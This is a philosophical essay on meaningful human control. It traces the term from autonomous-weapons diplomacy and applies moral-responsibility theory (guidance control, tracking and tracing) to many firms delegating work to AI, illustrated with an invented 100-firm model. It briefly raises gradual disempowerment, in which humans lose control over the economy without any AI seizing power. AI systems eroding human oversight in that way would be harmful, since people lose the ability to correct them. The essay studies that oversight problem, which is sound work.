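# Meaningful human control and economy-wide delegation to AI

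## Where meaningful human control comes from and what is being asked of it

An automated system is under meaningful human control when humans control it well enough to remain morally responsible for what it does. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no further human action once someone has activated them. Diplomats in Geneva are still arguing over the phrase. Philosophers have since applied the idea to self-driving cars and other civilian machines. Applying it to a whole economy, in which many firms, people and governments each hand work to AI, is a much bigger stretch, and it is not clear that the idea works there.

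### A phrase from the weapons debate

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate with *Killer Robots* (2013) by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for legal limits on weapons. The group had noticed a tension between two official British positions. The government had promised parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. But the Ministry of Defence had written in a 2011 doctrine note that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step, and entirely legal provided the controlling system properly assessed the rules of war. The two positions are compatible if "human control" means very little. A human sets some parameters for any weapon's mission, however autonomous the weapon, so on a loose enough reading every weapon is under human control.

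Article 36 set out three requirements for meaningful human control over an individual attack. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system has proposed this object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its results. The group added that control stops being meaningful once a system carries out several attacks that each require a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

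The older question was whether a human was "in the loop" (approving each strike) or "on the loop" (watching, with the power to step in). But having a human in the loop guarantees little, because it would include a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else, as Article 36 (2014) pointed out. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, similarly argued that "control" is more exact than the ambiguous "loop" and less passive than "judgment", the word in US policy. States were quick to support the idea. At the UN's first expert meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014, most of the countries that spoke stressed meaningful human control over targeting and attack decisions, according to Human Rights Watch (2014).

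The phrase appealed for its ambiguity as well as its exactness. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit this "constructive ambiguity" with letting governments with quite different positions use the same words. Diplomats also disagreed over how to define "autonomous". Britain reserved the word for systems that understand higher-level intent, which excludes every weapon that exists or is expected. The American definition covered anything that selects and engages targets after activation, which arguably includes landmines. Diplomats could avoid choosing between these definitions by asking how much control people should have over weapons in general.

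Meaningful human control has remained an ambiguous term. Some take it to mean that an operator makes every critical decision, above all the decision to attack a given target, while others, as UNIDIR noted, think good design and reliable behaviour can provide enough control. The defence analyst Paul Scharre observed that large numbers of existing, uncontroversial weapons failed one strict set of minimum standards that speakers proposed in 2014. Article 36 (2016) acknowledged that different actors were using its phrase in different ways.

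### Three worries about autonomous weapons

Meaningful human control is meant to address the objections to autonomous weapons, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) sort into three kinds in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

- Wrongful attacks. The laws of war require an attacker to tell combatants from civilians, to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain, and to use force only where it is necessary. Robots of the near future will not manage this, the objection runs, so handing them the job will mean more crimes and more mistakes.
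- Machines deciding on life and death. On this view it is wrong in principle to leave a human life in a machine's hands, however good the machine is.
- The responsibility gap. This is a harm for which nobody can fairly bear responsibility, because nobody had the right kind of control over it.

The first worry is a prediction about technology, and better technology could prove it wrong. As Amoroso and Tamburrini report, the roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested that suitably restrained machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they have no fear or anger to cloud their judgement, though he saw daunting problems on the way. A weapon that never hit the wrong target would resolve the first worry but not the second.

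The responsibility gap is easy to confuse with ordinary evasion of blame. Suppose a drone, once programmed and launched, picks its own targets and kills civilians by mistake. The programmer did not choose the target. The commander ordered the launch but could not have foreseen this strike. The operator could watch on a screen but had neither the time nor the information to intervene. Punishing the drone itself would make no sense. One of these people may have been careless, in which case there is no gap. But they may all have done their jobs properly, leaving no one who can fairly be blamed for the deaths.

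Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain why a law making the commander answer for whatever the drone does would achieve little. Some kinds of legal liability require only a fairly simple causal link. Under strict liability, for example, a person owes compensation whether or not they were at fault. But criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and convicting somebody who lacked these is both unfair and difficult. So the control has to exist before responsibility can rest on it. Their account of that control has two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons (tracking), and someone involved must understand the system and its moral weight (tracing).

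Amoroso and Tamburrini address the same worries in practical terms and assign a human role to each. A person must serve as a "fail-safe actor", to stop an attack that is going wrong; as an "accountability attractor", so that someone can properly answer for it; and as a "moral agency enactor", so that a being capable of moral judgement makes the life-or-death decision.

### Where the negotiations stand

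This debate takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts or bans particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts under the convention worked on a draft from 2024 to 2026 and adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, but complained that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text.

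Delegates' statements later that month, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, suggest that the agreement is thin. Austria regretted the loss of important paragraphs and the last-minute changes by a few delegations. Russia agreed that human control is important to obeying the laws of war, but said each state should decide on the forms and methods of that control. If they do, the phrase will be about as open to interpretation as Article 36 found it in 2013, with every government promising human control and deciding for itself what that means.

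The convention's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross had urged states to open negotiations there on a new protocol. It would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and limit the targets, area, duration and scale of use of the rest. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel did not, as Reuters reported in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Because the convention works by consensus, a few opponents were enough to block such rules.

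The conference did agree on a mandate for the expert group to draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028. According to the legal news service Jurist, states put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework until the drafting is over. The Swiss chair called the deal a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. The Red Cross regretted the deal and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. After thirteen years, the phrase has many supporters, but governments have not agreed on what it requires or whether to make it law.

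### Why the weapons case is tidy

Although the diplomats disagree, they have the big advantage of knowing what they are trying to control. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft as of December 2025, describes the object as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target. Under the draft, people in a responsible chain of command limit the system's types of target, its area, how long it runs and how many engagements it may undertake alone. The system cannot significantly change its mission without human intervention, and there is a way to shut it down in time. States and people remain responsible, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

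For some weapons, it is unclear what counts as a single attack. Israel's Harpy NG, which Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, can circle over an assigned area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar to destroy, which could count as one attack or an open-ended series of them. But even then, a person launched the weapon on someone else's order.

UNIDIR recognized early that much depends on what humans are meant to control. It printed the phrase as a question, "Meaningful Human Control over ______?", and offered weapon systems, their critical functions and individual attacks as possible answers. The choice matters to negotiators, but all three involve the same device under the same command.

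Meaningful human control could also mean control over something like the number of jobs open to beginners or the stability of a market. A firm delegates to AI when it hands a decision or a piece of work to an AI system that carries it out without the firm making each choice along the way. The firm is the system's principal, the person or body on whose behalf the system acts. Economy-wide delegation occurs when many separate actors do this and no one decides on the total. An aggregate outcome is a result of all these delegations together that none of the actors chose as such.

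The draft's safeguards don't work for an aggregate outcome, which many firms' systems produce together. Each firm may have an excellent chain of command over its own system, but there is no chain of command over the firms. Governments regulate firms rather than command them, and they also delegate to AI themselves. Each firm can limit what its own system does, but nobody set limits on the combined effect, because nobody launched the systems as a whole. A firm's off switch stops only its own system, one of thousands.

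Prediction also gets harder when people across the economy delegate to AI, because much of each system's environment then consists of other people's systems. UNIDIR had already warned, about single weapons, that a predictable action can have surprising results in a particular environment.

In the weapons debate, the worry is that a machine will do something its commander did not intend. In the economic case, every system may do exactly what its principal asked, and every principal may have delegated willingly. Even then, humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any AI seizing power, a thesis known as gradual disempowerment. Of the three objections to autonomous weapons, the one about life and death mostly does not apply to the economic case, since hardly anyone thinks it wrong in itself to let a machine set a price. The objections about bad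 results and missing responsibility still apply.

When many actors each freely delegate to AI and the combined result is something none of them chose, have humans lost the kind of control over that result that the principle of meaningful human control was meant to protect?

Both answers have some appeal. Everyone acted voluntarily and got a system that followed instructions, which seems like control, but the result may be one that every participant would have voted against.

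### A hundred firms

In an invented example, 100 identical firms can each delegate their work to AI or carry on as before. Delegating gains a firm 10 units, but the firm then stops training beginners, which shrinks the pool of experienced workers that all the firms share. Each firm that delegates therefore makes hiring slightly harder for every firm, itself included, and leaves each of them 0.2 units worse off. Every AI system does what its firm asks, so none of this harm comes from a malfunction.

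If *n* firms delegate, each of them ends up with 10 − 0.2*n*, and every other firm ends up with −0.2*n*. If no firm delegates, they all end up with 0. If all 100 delegate, each gains 10 but loses 0.2 for each of the 100 firms that delegate, so it ends up with 10 − 20 = −10.

In a milder version, each delegation costs every firm 0.05 instead of 0.2, so full delegation leaves each firm at 10 − 5 = +5.

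| | Harsh version | Mild version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each delegation to every firm | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Each firm's result if none delegate | 0 | 0 |
| Each firm's result if all delegate | −10 | +5 |
| What a firm gains by its own choice to delegate | 9.8 | 9.95 |

The last row is the firm's gain of 10 minus the cost its own delegation imposes on it. This amount is the same whether none or all of the other 99 firms delegate, so in both versions every firm does better by delegating, whatever the others decide.

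## Guidance control, regulative control and outcomes produced by many people

All 100 firms in the example choose freely, and in the harsh version they all end up worse off. Whether they controlled that result depends on what counts as control. The philosophers who proposed the two conditions for meaningful human control adapted their idea of control from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza had in mind one person doing one thing, such as turning a car or firing a gun, but they also extended the theory to the consequences of actions, so we can try applying it to the firms.

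### Two kinds of control

*Precis of My Way* (Fischer, 2010) distinguishes guidance control from regulative control with a case like this one. A driver who wants to turn right signals, turns the wheel and guides the car round the corner, though she could just as easily have gone left. She has guidance control because she actually steers the car in the normal way. She also has regulative control because she has the power to steer it somewhere else.

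Now suppose the steering is broken, though she doesn't know it. If she tried to turn left, the car would veer right along exactly the same path. She never tries, so the fault doesn't affect what happens. Similarly, in a driving-school car with two sets of controls, the learner steers right herself, while the instructor sits ready to force the turn if she does anything else. In both cars the driver has guidance control without regulative control. As Fischer puts it, she controls the car but does not have control over its movements. She is still guiding the car, unlike a driver whose sneeze sends it to the right.

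One objection is that the driver could at least have tried to turn left. In 1969, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt designed a kind of example that removes even that option. In the version in Fischer's *Responsibility and Self-Expression* (1999), Jones is in a voting booth choosing between Gore and Bush. A neurosurgeon called Black has secretly put a device in Jones's brain. If Jones is about to choose Bush, an involuntary pattern in his brain will reveal this, and the device will make him choose and vote for Gore. But Jones thinks it over and picks Gore by himself, so the device only monitors him. He seems fully responsible for his vote, although he could not have voted otherwise.

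Jones still has one alternative, since his brain could have shown the other pattern. Fischer calls this a "flicker of freedom" and thinks it is far too weak to make anyone responsible, because Jones would not have shown the other pattern on purpose. Several critics have looked for a more substantial alternative. Michael McKenna, for example, argues that Jones could have avoided being the author of his vote. Fischer replies that Jones would have avoided it only by accident.

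Frankfurt's reasoning, which Fischer quotes, is that the missing alternative plays no part in explaining what the person did, so it seems gratuitous to give it any weight. Fischer also does not want our standing as responsible people to depend on whether physicists find that the laws of nature settle every event in advance or leave a little to chance. If everything is settled in advance, perhaps nobody has regulative control. People could still have guidance control, which Fischer and Ravizza hold is all the control that responsibility requires.

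### What guidance control takes

Guidance control requires that the process producing an act respond to reasons and be the person's own. Fischer calls this process a mechanism, by which he means little more than the way the act came about. In Jones's case the mechanism is ordinary deliberation. Black's device would have been a different mechanism, so what it would have done is not evidence of how well Jones's deliberation responds to reasons.

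*The Inevitable*, a 1992 paper by Fischer and Ravizza, required a mechanism to be only "weakly" responsive to reasons. This meant that in some possible situation the mechanism operated, the person had a reason to do otherwise, and the person did otherwise for that reason. Someone who would respond to one bizarre incentive and nothing else meets this standard. "Strong" responsiveness means that the person would act on any sufficient reason to do otherwise. This is too strict, because it would excuse everyone who sees the better course but through weakness fails to take it. Fischer and Ravizza's later standard, "moderate" responsiveness, falls between the two. It requires a person to recognise reasons, including moral ones, in an intelligible pattern, but demands much less of their readiness to act on those reasons.

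The second part, ownership, deals with hypnosis and brainwashing. Even if a manipulator installed a mechanism that responded to reasons very well, we would hesitate to blame the victim. For Fischer, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for acting from it, which involves certain beliefs about themselves and their effects on the world. He admits that a fair number of philosophers dislike this part of the theory and says he could do without it if he had to.

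### From acts to outcomes

Jones is responsible for his vote, but who wins the election depends on millions of other people. Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *The Inevitable*, therefore assess responsibility for a consequence in two stages. The mechanism leading to the act must respond to reasons, as before. The process leading from the act to the outcome must also be sensitive to action, meaning that, with certain other causes held fixed, the outcome would have been different if the person had acted differently.

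Which other causes? Suppose that someone does A, and that A causes an outcome C. On their definition, the sequence leading to C is responsive if there is some other act, A*, that meets two conditions:

1. There is a possible situation in which the same kind of mechanism operates, the person has a reason to do A*, and the person does it.
2. If the person did A*, the same kind of process took place, and all the triggering events that did not actually occur still did not occur, then C would not occur.

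A triggering event is one that would start a chain of causes leading to C. The test removes only triggering events that "did not actually occur", so it excludes backup causes that never came into play but keeps everything other people actually did.

In one of Fischer and Ravizza's examples, Sam decides to murder the mayor. His friend Jack has put a device in Sam's brain that will make him go through with it if he wavers, but Sam never wavers and Jack never uses the device. If Sam had not pulled the trigger and the device had still not been used, the mayor would have lived. So Sam is responsible for the mayor's death, even though he could not have prevented it.

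In *Missile*, Elizabeth has already launched a missile at Washington. Joan cannot stop it, but she uses a weapon to push it towards a less crowded part of the city. The test leaves Elizabeth's launch in place because it really happened, so Washington gets bombed whatever Joan does. Joan may therefore be responsible for where the missile lands, but she is not responsible for the bombing of Washington.

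Whittle (2017), in *Responsibility in Context*, discusses a different case under the same name, based on Fischer and Ravizza's 1998 book. Elizabeth launches a missile that destroys a city, and if she had not, Carla would have launched one with the same result. Elizabeth is responsible, because Carla's launch never took place and so is set aside when judging Elizabeth's responsibility. Neither Joan nor Elizabeth could have saved the city; the difference is that in Joan's case somebody else had already acted. In an economy, the other people have usually already acted or are acting at the same time.

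In *Sharks*, a case about failing to act, John sees a child drowning and can't be bothered to help. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* gives the usual verdict that John may be responsible for deciding not to try, and for not trying, but not for failing to save the child. The test can deliver this verdict, since the child was already drowning and the sharks would only have stopped the rescue. But one could also call the attack on John a triggering event that never occurred. The test would then remove it, and John would be responsible for failing to save the child. Whittle mentions a proposal by the philosopher Byrd that natural events should never count as triggers. This would remove the ambiguity, but Fischer and Ravizza had included natural events deliberately, because Frankfurt had pointed out that a force of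 nature could play the role of Jack's device. Fischer and Ravizza concede that the notion of a triggering event has unclear boundaries.

The two stages are in some tension. Fischer denies that people must make a difference to the world to be responsible for their acts, and he thinks the value of acting freely lies in a kind of self-expression. Responsibility for an outcome, though, does require that the act make a difference once unused backups are set aside. This requirement causes the problem when many people act.

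### The test applied to the firms

A firm is a group agent, an organised body that can form aims and act on them as one, so its way of reaching decisions can serve as the mechanism. We assume that the firms own these mechanisms. The mechanisms also respond to reasons, at least commercial ones. A firm that delegates to gain 10 units would presumably refuse if delegating cost it 11. Fischer and Ravizza add that a person must not bring about an outcome solely because they think it is inevitable. The firms also meet this condition, since they delegate to make money.

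That leaves sensitivity to action. In the harsh version, if one firm refuses while the other 99 delegate, each firm's loss falls from 20 to 19.8. Refusing costs that firm 9.8 and saves the other 99 firms 0.2 each, or 19.8 in total. A single firm's choice therefore affects the outcome, and by this test each firm has guidance control over the fact that the loss is 20 rather than 19.8.

But that 0.2 matters less than whether delegation has left the firms worse off than if none of them had delegated. A delegating firm is worse off once 51 or more firms delegate. When all 100 delegate, one refusal raises the others from −10 to −9.8, and it would take 50 refusals to bring the remaining firms back to zero. Like Joan, each firm then has some control over how bad the outcome is but none over whether it is bad.

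A threshold makes this starker. Suppose that firms lose nothing while fewer than 60 of them have stopped training beginners, but that at 60 the pool of experienced workers collapses and every firm loses 20. A firm still gains 10 by delegating.

| Other firms that delegate | Result for a firm that delegates | Result for a firm that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 58 | +10 | 0 |
| 59 | −10 | 0 |
| 60 to 99 | −10 | −20 |

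Delegating is the better choice for a firm unless exactly 59 others delegate. When all 100 delegate, a firm that refused instead would lose another 10 and help nobody, because the other 99 delegations are still far more than enough to cause the collapse. The test holds those 99 fixed because they actually happened, so the loss occurs whatever this firm does, and the process is not sensitive to its action. The firms are identical, so the same is true of each of them, and no firm has guidance control over the collapse.

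If exactly 60 firms delegate, any one of them could avert the collapse by refusing, so all 60 have guidance control over it. If one more firm delegates, none of the 61 does. This result is strange because the original 60 lose control of the outcome without any change in their reasons, decisions or behaviour.

Fischer and Ravizza would object to this too. In *Joint Assassins*, Charlie and Betty, unaware of each other, shoot the president at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed her. They argue that if Betty's shot excused Charlie, Charlie's shot would excuse Betty, and nobody would be even partly responsible, which is manifestly implausible. They say in a footnote that their definition is meant for individual responsibility and does not cover simultaneous causes. For those, it might be necessary to "bracket" (set aside) the other cause. With Betty's shot set aside, whether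 the president dies depends on what Charlie does.

Bracketing works for two assassins because each bullet is enough on its own. It's much less clear how to apply it to the firms. If we set aside all 99 others, there is no collapse whether or not this firm delegates, and if we set aside none, there is a collapse either way. This firm's choice makes a difference only if we set aside exactly 40 others, no matter which, so that it becomes the 60th. But Fischer and Ravizza give no reason for setting aside some real causes and not others, and picking the number that makes the firm matter seems to assume the answer. They acknowledge that they can't fully pursue such cases.

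### The published objection

In *Moral Responsibility and Jointly Determined Consequences*, Brown objects that the account cannot handle ordinary cases in which several people determine a consequence together. This is a more serious problem than failing on an exotic thought experiment, such as one about assassins who fire at the same instant, because people routinely pollute, vote, drive and invest together.

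*Joint Responsibility without Individual Control* (Björnsson 2010) describes an ordinary case in which Alice, Bill and Cecil each paint a boat and pour the leftover solvent into a lake, unaware of the others. The combined solvent kills the fish. Solvent from any two of them would have been enough, so none of the three could have saved the fish by acting differently alone. Nearly everyone Björnsson asked thought the three were responsible for the dead fish. This was not a proper survey, but the verdict is hard to reject. The threshold version of the firms case has the same structure, except that there are 100 polluters and it takes 60 of them to cause the harm.

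One could accept this result and say that each polluter is responsible only for pouring solvent. But then nobody is responsible for the deaths of the fish, even though three people's recklessness caused them, which looks like an ordinary responsibility gap. Most philosophers would prefer to repair the account, and there are three main ways to try.

### Partial responsibility

Perhaps each firm is responsible for part of the outcome. In the incremental version, that part is easy to calculate, since each delegation accounts for 0.2 of a loss of 20, or one per cent. In the threshold version, the loss can't be divided this way, because each firm alone adds nothing to it.

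*Brute Luck and Responsibility* (Vallentyne 2010) offers a way to measure partial responsibility, which Vallentyne thinks Fischer and Ravizza never dealt with systematically. On this account, people are responsible for an outcome to the extent that their choice raised its chance above what it was just before they chose, provided they knew this. Suppose two people shoot a victim simultaneously, and each had been only 1% likely to fire. The chance of the victim being shot was 1.99%, and each choice raised it to 100%, so each shooter is almost fully responsible. The shares don't have to add up to 100%, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity to be divided among the people involved.

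This measure works badly for the firms. Suppose that each firm is independently 60% likely to delegate. A firm's choice affects whether the collapse happens only if exactly 59 of the others delegate, which has a chance of about 8%. Since the firm was already fairly likely to delegate, its decision to do so raises the chance of collapse by only about three percentage points. If each firm is 90% likely to delegate, the increase is less than one in a thousand trillion. Each firm then has almost no responsibility on this measure, even though the collapse is almost certain. Competition that pushes every firm towards delegating reduces each firm's responsibility in this way, so the measure performs worst in the very situation that worries people about economy-wide delegation.

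The order of events matters too. On Vallentyne's view, if one shooter fires first and makes the death certain, a second shooter is not responsible for the death. If the firms delegate one after another, the firms from the 61st onwards would likewise not be responsible for the outcome, though they behaved exactly like the first 60.

Fischer and Ravizza could not adopt this measure anyway. It assigns no responsibility for a choice that earlier events determined, and guidance control is supposed to be possible even then.

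### Contributing without making a difference

A second repair is to hold that a firm can help cause the collapse even though the collapse would have happened without that firm. Whittle defends a version of this using a case from Sartorio's *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* (2004). A chemical leak will cause an explosion unless two workers press their buttons at the same moment. Neither can prevent the explosion alone, and each independently decides to keep reading a magazine, so the plant blows up.

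Whittle borrows a method from recent theories of causation for testing whether one worker's failure was a cause. We may change other facts as long as the change alone would not alter the outcome, which Whittle calls staying within the "redundancy range". If only the second worker had pressed the button, the explosion would still have happened, so we may suppose that the second worker pressed it. The explosion then depends on whether the first worker presses it too, so the first worker's failure counts as a cause.

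This provides the rule that bracketing lacked. When all 100 firms delegate, we may suppose that up to 40 others refused, because the collapse would still occur with 60 delegating. The number 40 therefore no longer looks arbitrary. Once 40 have refused, the collapse would not occur if the firm we are examining refused too. This is true whichever firm we examine, so each firm's delegation is a cause of the collapse.

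The rule is too broad. Suppose that the second button is automatic and has jammed. The structure is the same, yet most people do not think that the remaining worker is responsible for the explosion. Whittle answers that causal claims depend on which alternatives we treat as serious possibilities. We take the jam for granted because the button was going to stay jammed, whereas a worker might easily have pressed it. Which possibilities we treat as serious also depends on what we expect of people. Even if the second worker was so lazy that there was no chance they would press the button, we still treat their pressing it as a serious possibility, because it was their job to do so.

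Whether each firm counts as a cause of the collapse therefore depends largely on whether refusal is a serious possibility. If competition makes refusing commercially unthinkable, and no law or custom requires firms to train beginners, the other 99 start to resemble the jammed button. Each firm can treat the others' choices as fixed and say that its own choice caused nothing. If firms had a recognised duty to train beginners, refusal would count as a serious possibility even when it was unlikely. Oddly, it seems to follow that a training rule nobody obeyed could make all 100 firms causes of the collapse.

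Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, tries to find a difference that even a redundant act makes. As long as the outcome might or might not occur, one more harmful act brings it closer or makes it more secure. When all 100 firms delegate, it would take 41 refusals to prevent the collapse, but after one firm refuses, 40 more are enough. So a firm has a reason to refuse if the others really might refuse too.

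Both proposals seem reasonable as accounts of causing harm, but someone can cause a harm without controlling it. Guidance control was supposed to link the outcome to the person's reasons. Sam's bullet killed the mayor because Sam decided to shoot, and a different decision would have spared the mayor if Jack had not intervened. But a firm might find an excellent reason to prevent the collapse and act on it, and the collapse would still happen because of the 99 other firms. We can't fairly ignore those firms as we might an idle backup like Jack, because they actually delegated.

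### Control by the group

Perhaps we should look for control in the firms as a group rather than in each firm. Sartorio says that the workers' failure to press the buttons together caused the explosion, and that neither worker's individual failure did. Each worker shares responsibility for that joint failure and, through it, for the explosion. In the threshold version, the cause would be the failure of 41 firms to refuse together.

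Sartorio's main argument is that two wrongs should not cancel each other out. The explosion happened because both workers behaved badly, so neither can use the other's misconduct as an excuse. This is convincing for the workers, who ignored an emergency that it was their job to handle. It is less convincing for a firm that bought a useful AI system, because delegating may not be wrong, especially if the firm would otherwise go out of business.

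Björnsson's explanation of the lake has the same limitation. He compares it with a case in which Adam is the only polluter and a natural poison from the mud would have killed the fish anyway. Most people are reluctant to hold Adam responsible for the dead fish, although he behaved just as Alice did. Björnsson concludes that Alice, Bill and Cecil are jointly responsible in the original case, because the fish died as a result of the three not caring enough about the environment. They would not be responsible if they had been blamelessly ignorant of what the solvent could do. By the same reasoning, the firms are jointly responsible for the collapse if it happened because they didn't care enough about the supply of trained workers. If they cared a good deal and delegated because refusing alone would have been costly and useless, the case against them is much weaker.

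Joint responsibility is not the same as control, as the title of Björnsson's paper indicates. The 100 firms together easily pass the second stage of the test for guidance control, because there would have been no collapse if at least 41 had refused. They fail the first stage, which requires a mechanism that responds to reasons and belongs to whoever is acting. The group has no such mechanism. Each firm has its own, which weighs only that firm's interests, and the example includes no process by which the firms could respond to the coming collapse with a collective decision.

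Fischer and Ravizza seem to rule out taking the mechanism from the individual firms and the sensitivity from the group. They require the two stages to connect, so that the act the responsive mechanism could have produced is also the act that would have changed the outcome. A single firm's mechanism could have produced only one refusal, but preventing the collapse would have taken 41. On their account, the firms therefore lack guidance control over the collapse, both separately and as an unorganised group. A trade association with the power to bind its members might have it, but whether the firms could form one and stop together is a question about their joint ability.

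The driver with the broken steering controlled where the car went, although she could not have gone any other way. Each firm, by contrast, could have refused to delegate, so it had regulative as well as guidance control over its own choice. But the firms had neither kind of control over the collapse that their choices produced.

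## Tracking and tracing in a single AI system

In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a person has guidance control when their own decision process responds to reasons. An autonomous weapon or a self-driving car puts a machine between the person's decision and its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven address this by counting the machine as part of the decision process. They draw on the view in cognitive science that thinking can extend beyond the brain into tools and surroundings. A commander's decision process then includes the drone's sensors and software, and we can ask whether the whole process responds to reasons and whether it belongs to anybody.

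On Fischer and Ravizza's account, responsibility does not require a power to act free of prior causes. A person can therefore remain responsible for a decision after delegating it to a machine, which lacks that power. Whether they do depends on how the delegation works.

### From reasons-responsiveness to tracking

A drone does not weigh reasons as a soldier does, so we need another way to define what it means for a drone to respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take one from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which is meant to explain why a true and well-supported belief can still fall short of knowledge.

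Suppose a tennis fan sees Federer serving for the match against Nadal in the Wimbledon final, switches off the television and concludes that Federer is champion. In fact it has started to rain, and the BBC is showing last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. Play later resumes and Federer wins. The fan had a true belief and good grounds for it, but was right by luck. For Nozick, a person knows something, call it P, when four things hold:

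1. P is true.
2. The person believes P.
3. If P were false, the person would not believe it.
4. If P were true, the person would believe it.

The tennis fan fails the third condition, because they would have believed Federer had won even if he had lost. The fourth condition is not redundant when P is already true, because it also covers slightly different situations in which P is still true. A belief that meets the last two conditions "tracks" the truth, much as the mercury in a thermometer follows the temperature.

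The same two conditionals can describe a machine. If a commander uses a system to check for children at a target, the system tracks the facts when both of these are true:

- If there were no children at the target, the system would not report any.
- If there were children at the target, the system would report them.

Because these conditionals concern what would happen in other circumstances, a good record is not enough to establish them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier, described by Ribeiro and colleagues in 2016, that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It labelled new pictures correctly, but most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background and the husky photographs did not, and the classifier was only detecting snow. To track wolves, it would have to meet three conditions:

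- When it receives a picture of a wolf, it labels the animal a wolf.
- If it received a picture of a husky or some other animal, whether in snow or among green plants, it would not label the animal a wolf.
- If it received a picture of a wolf in any of those settings, it would label the animal a wolf.

The classifier met the first condition on the pictures it received, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

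A system under meaningful human control must track people's reasons as well as the facts. If the figures at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander's reasons change, and the system's behaviour should change with them. The tracking condition requires a decision-making system to respond "demonstrably and verifiably" to "the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and machinery lie between the humans and the final effects. A statistical system that sometimes makes mistakes can still meet the condition, but someone has to decide how reliable it must be for its purpose.

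Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system that fails this condition to a person acting under a powerful drug or a phobia. The behaviour comes from the person's mind, but reasons don't affect it in the right way. They say this holds even if the system is efficient and achieves a worthy goal.

### From ownership to tracing

Guidance control also requires that the mechanism be the person's own. Someone who tosses a coin to settle an important matter makes the method their own by choosing it knowing that the result is random, so they can't blame the coin. With a machine, somebody must likewise understand what they are relying on and accept that others will judge them for the results.

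The person responsible may be far away when things go wrong. A drunk driver may be unable to choose responsibly at the moment of a crash, but we trace responsibility back to the earlier decision to drink. If someone else had secretly drugged the driver's tea, we would trace responsibility to that person instead.

Tracing is more complicated when many people are involved in a system. Modern airliners carry collision-avoidance systems that can take over in a split-second emergency. Pilots have a duty to check in advance that the equipment will let them do what they ought to do, and a pilot who neglects this may be responsible for a later accident. But pilots cannot inspect everything, so they rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If the pilot did nothing wrong, responsibility may trace back to one of them. Designers should not make it impossible or unduly hard for users to carry out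 their checks.

The tracing condition says that at least one human involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must meet both of these requirements:

- (a) They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world.
- (b) They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and their own role.

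A system that fails this condition resembles the victim of brainwashing, whose behaviour responds to somebody else's reasons.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing should ensure that there are people able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, not just someone to blame for them. However, the condition as worded requires only understanding. A junior engineer could meet it by knowing exactly what a system will do and that people will rightly blame its engineers, yet have no power to change the system.

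### What the conditions allow

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing as conditions that are each necessary for meaningful human control. Meeting both does not strictly prove that a system is under such control, but they generally treat it as controlled when they discuss examples. The conditions are more permissive than they sound in some ways and stricter in another.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to human reasons, but these can be the reasons of designers, programmers, legislators or policy-makers. A self-driving car that will not exceed the speed limit for an impatient driver may still be under meaningful human control, because it tracks the reasons of the public authority that set the limit. Somebody has to decide whose reasons are relevant, and that is a moral question, so two people could agree on everything a car does and still disagree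 about whether it is under meaningful human control.

The tracking and tracing conditions also allow a system to be under meaningful human control while serving bad ends. Suppose a commander knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, to gain a military advantage. The weapon ignores some important moral reasons, but it responds to the reasons of the person who deployed it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the weapon meets both conditions and that the commander is culpable.

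Tracing is strict because one person must meet both halves of it at the same time. For example, a weapon's programmers might know its limits very well but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders might accept that responsibility but, for lack of training, overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody then has both the technical understanding and the sense of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that this leaves a responsibility gap, even though everyone involved means well and the necessary knowledge exists. A large organisation could easily end up in this position.

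### Which reasons a system should track

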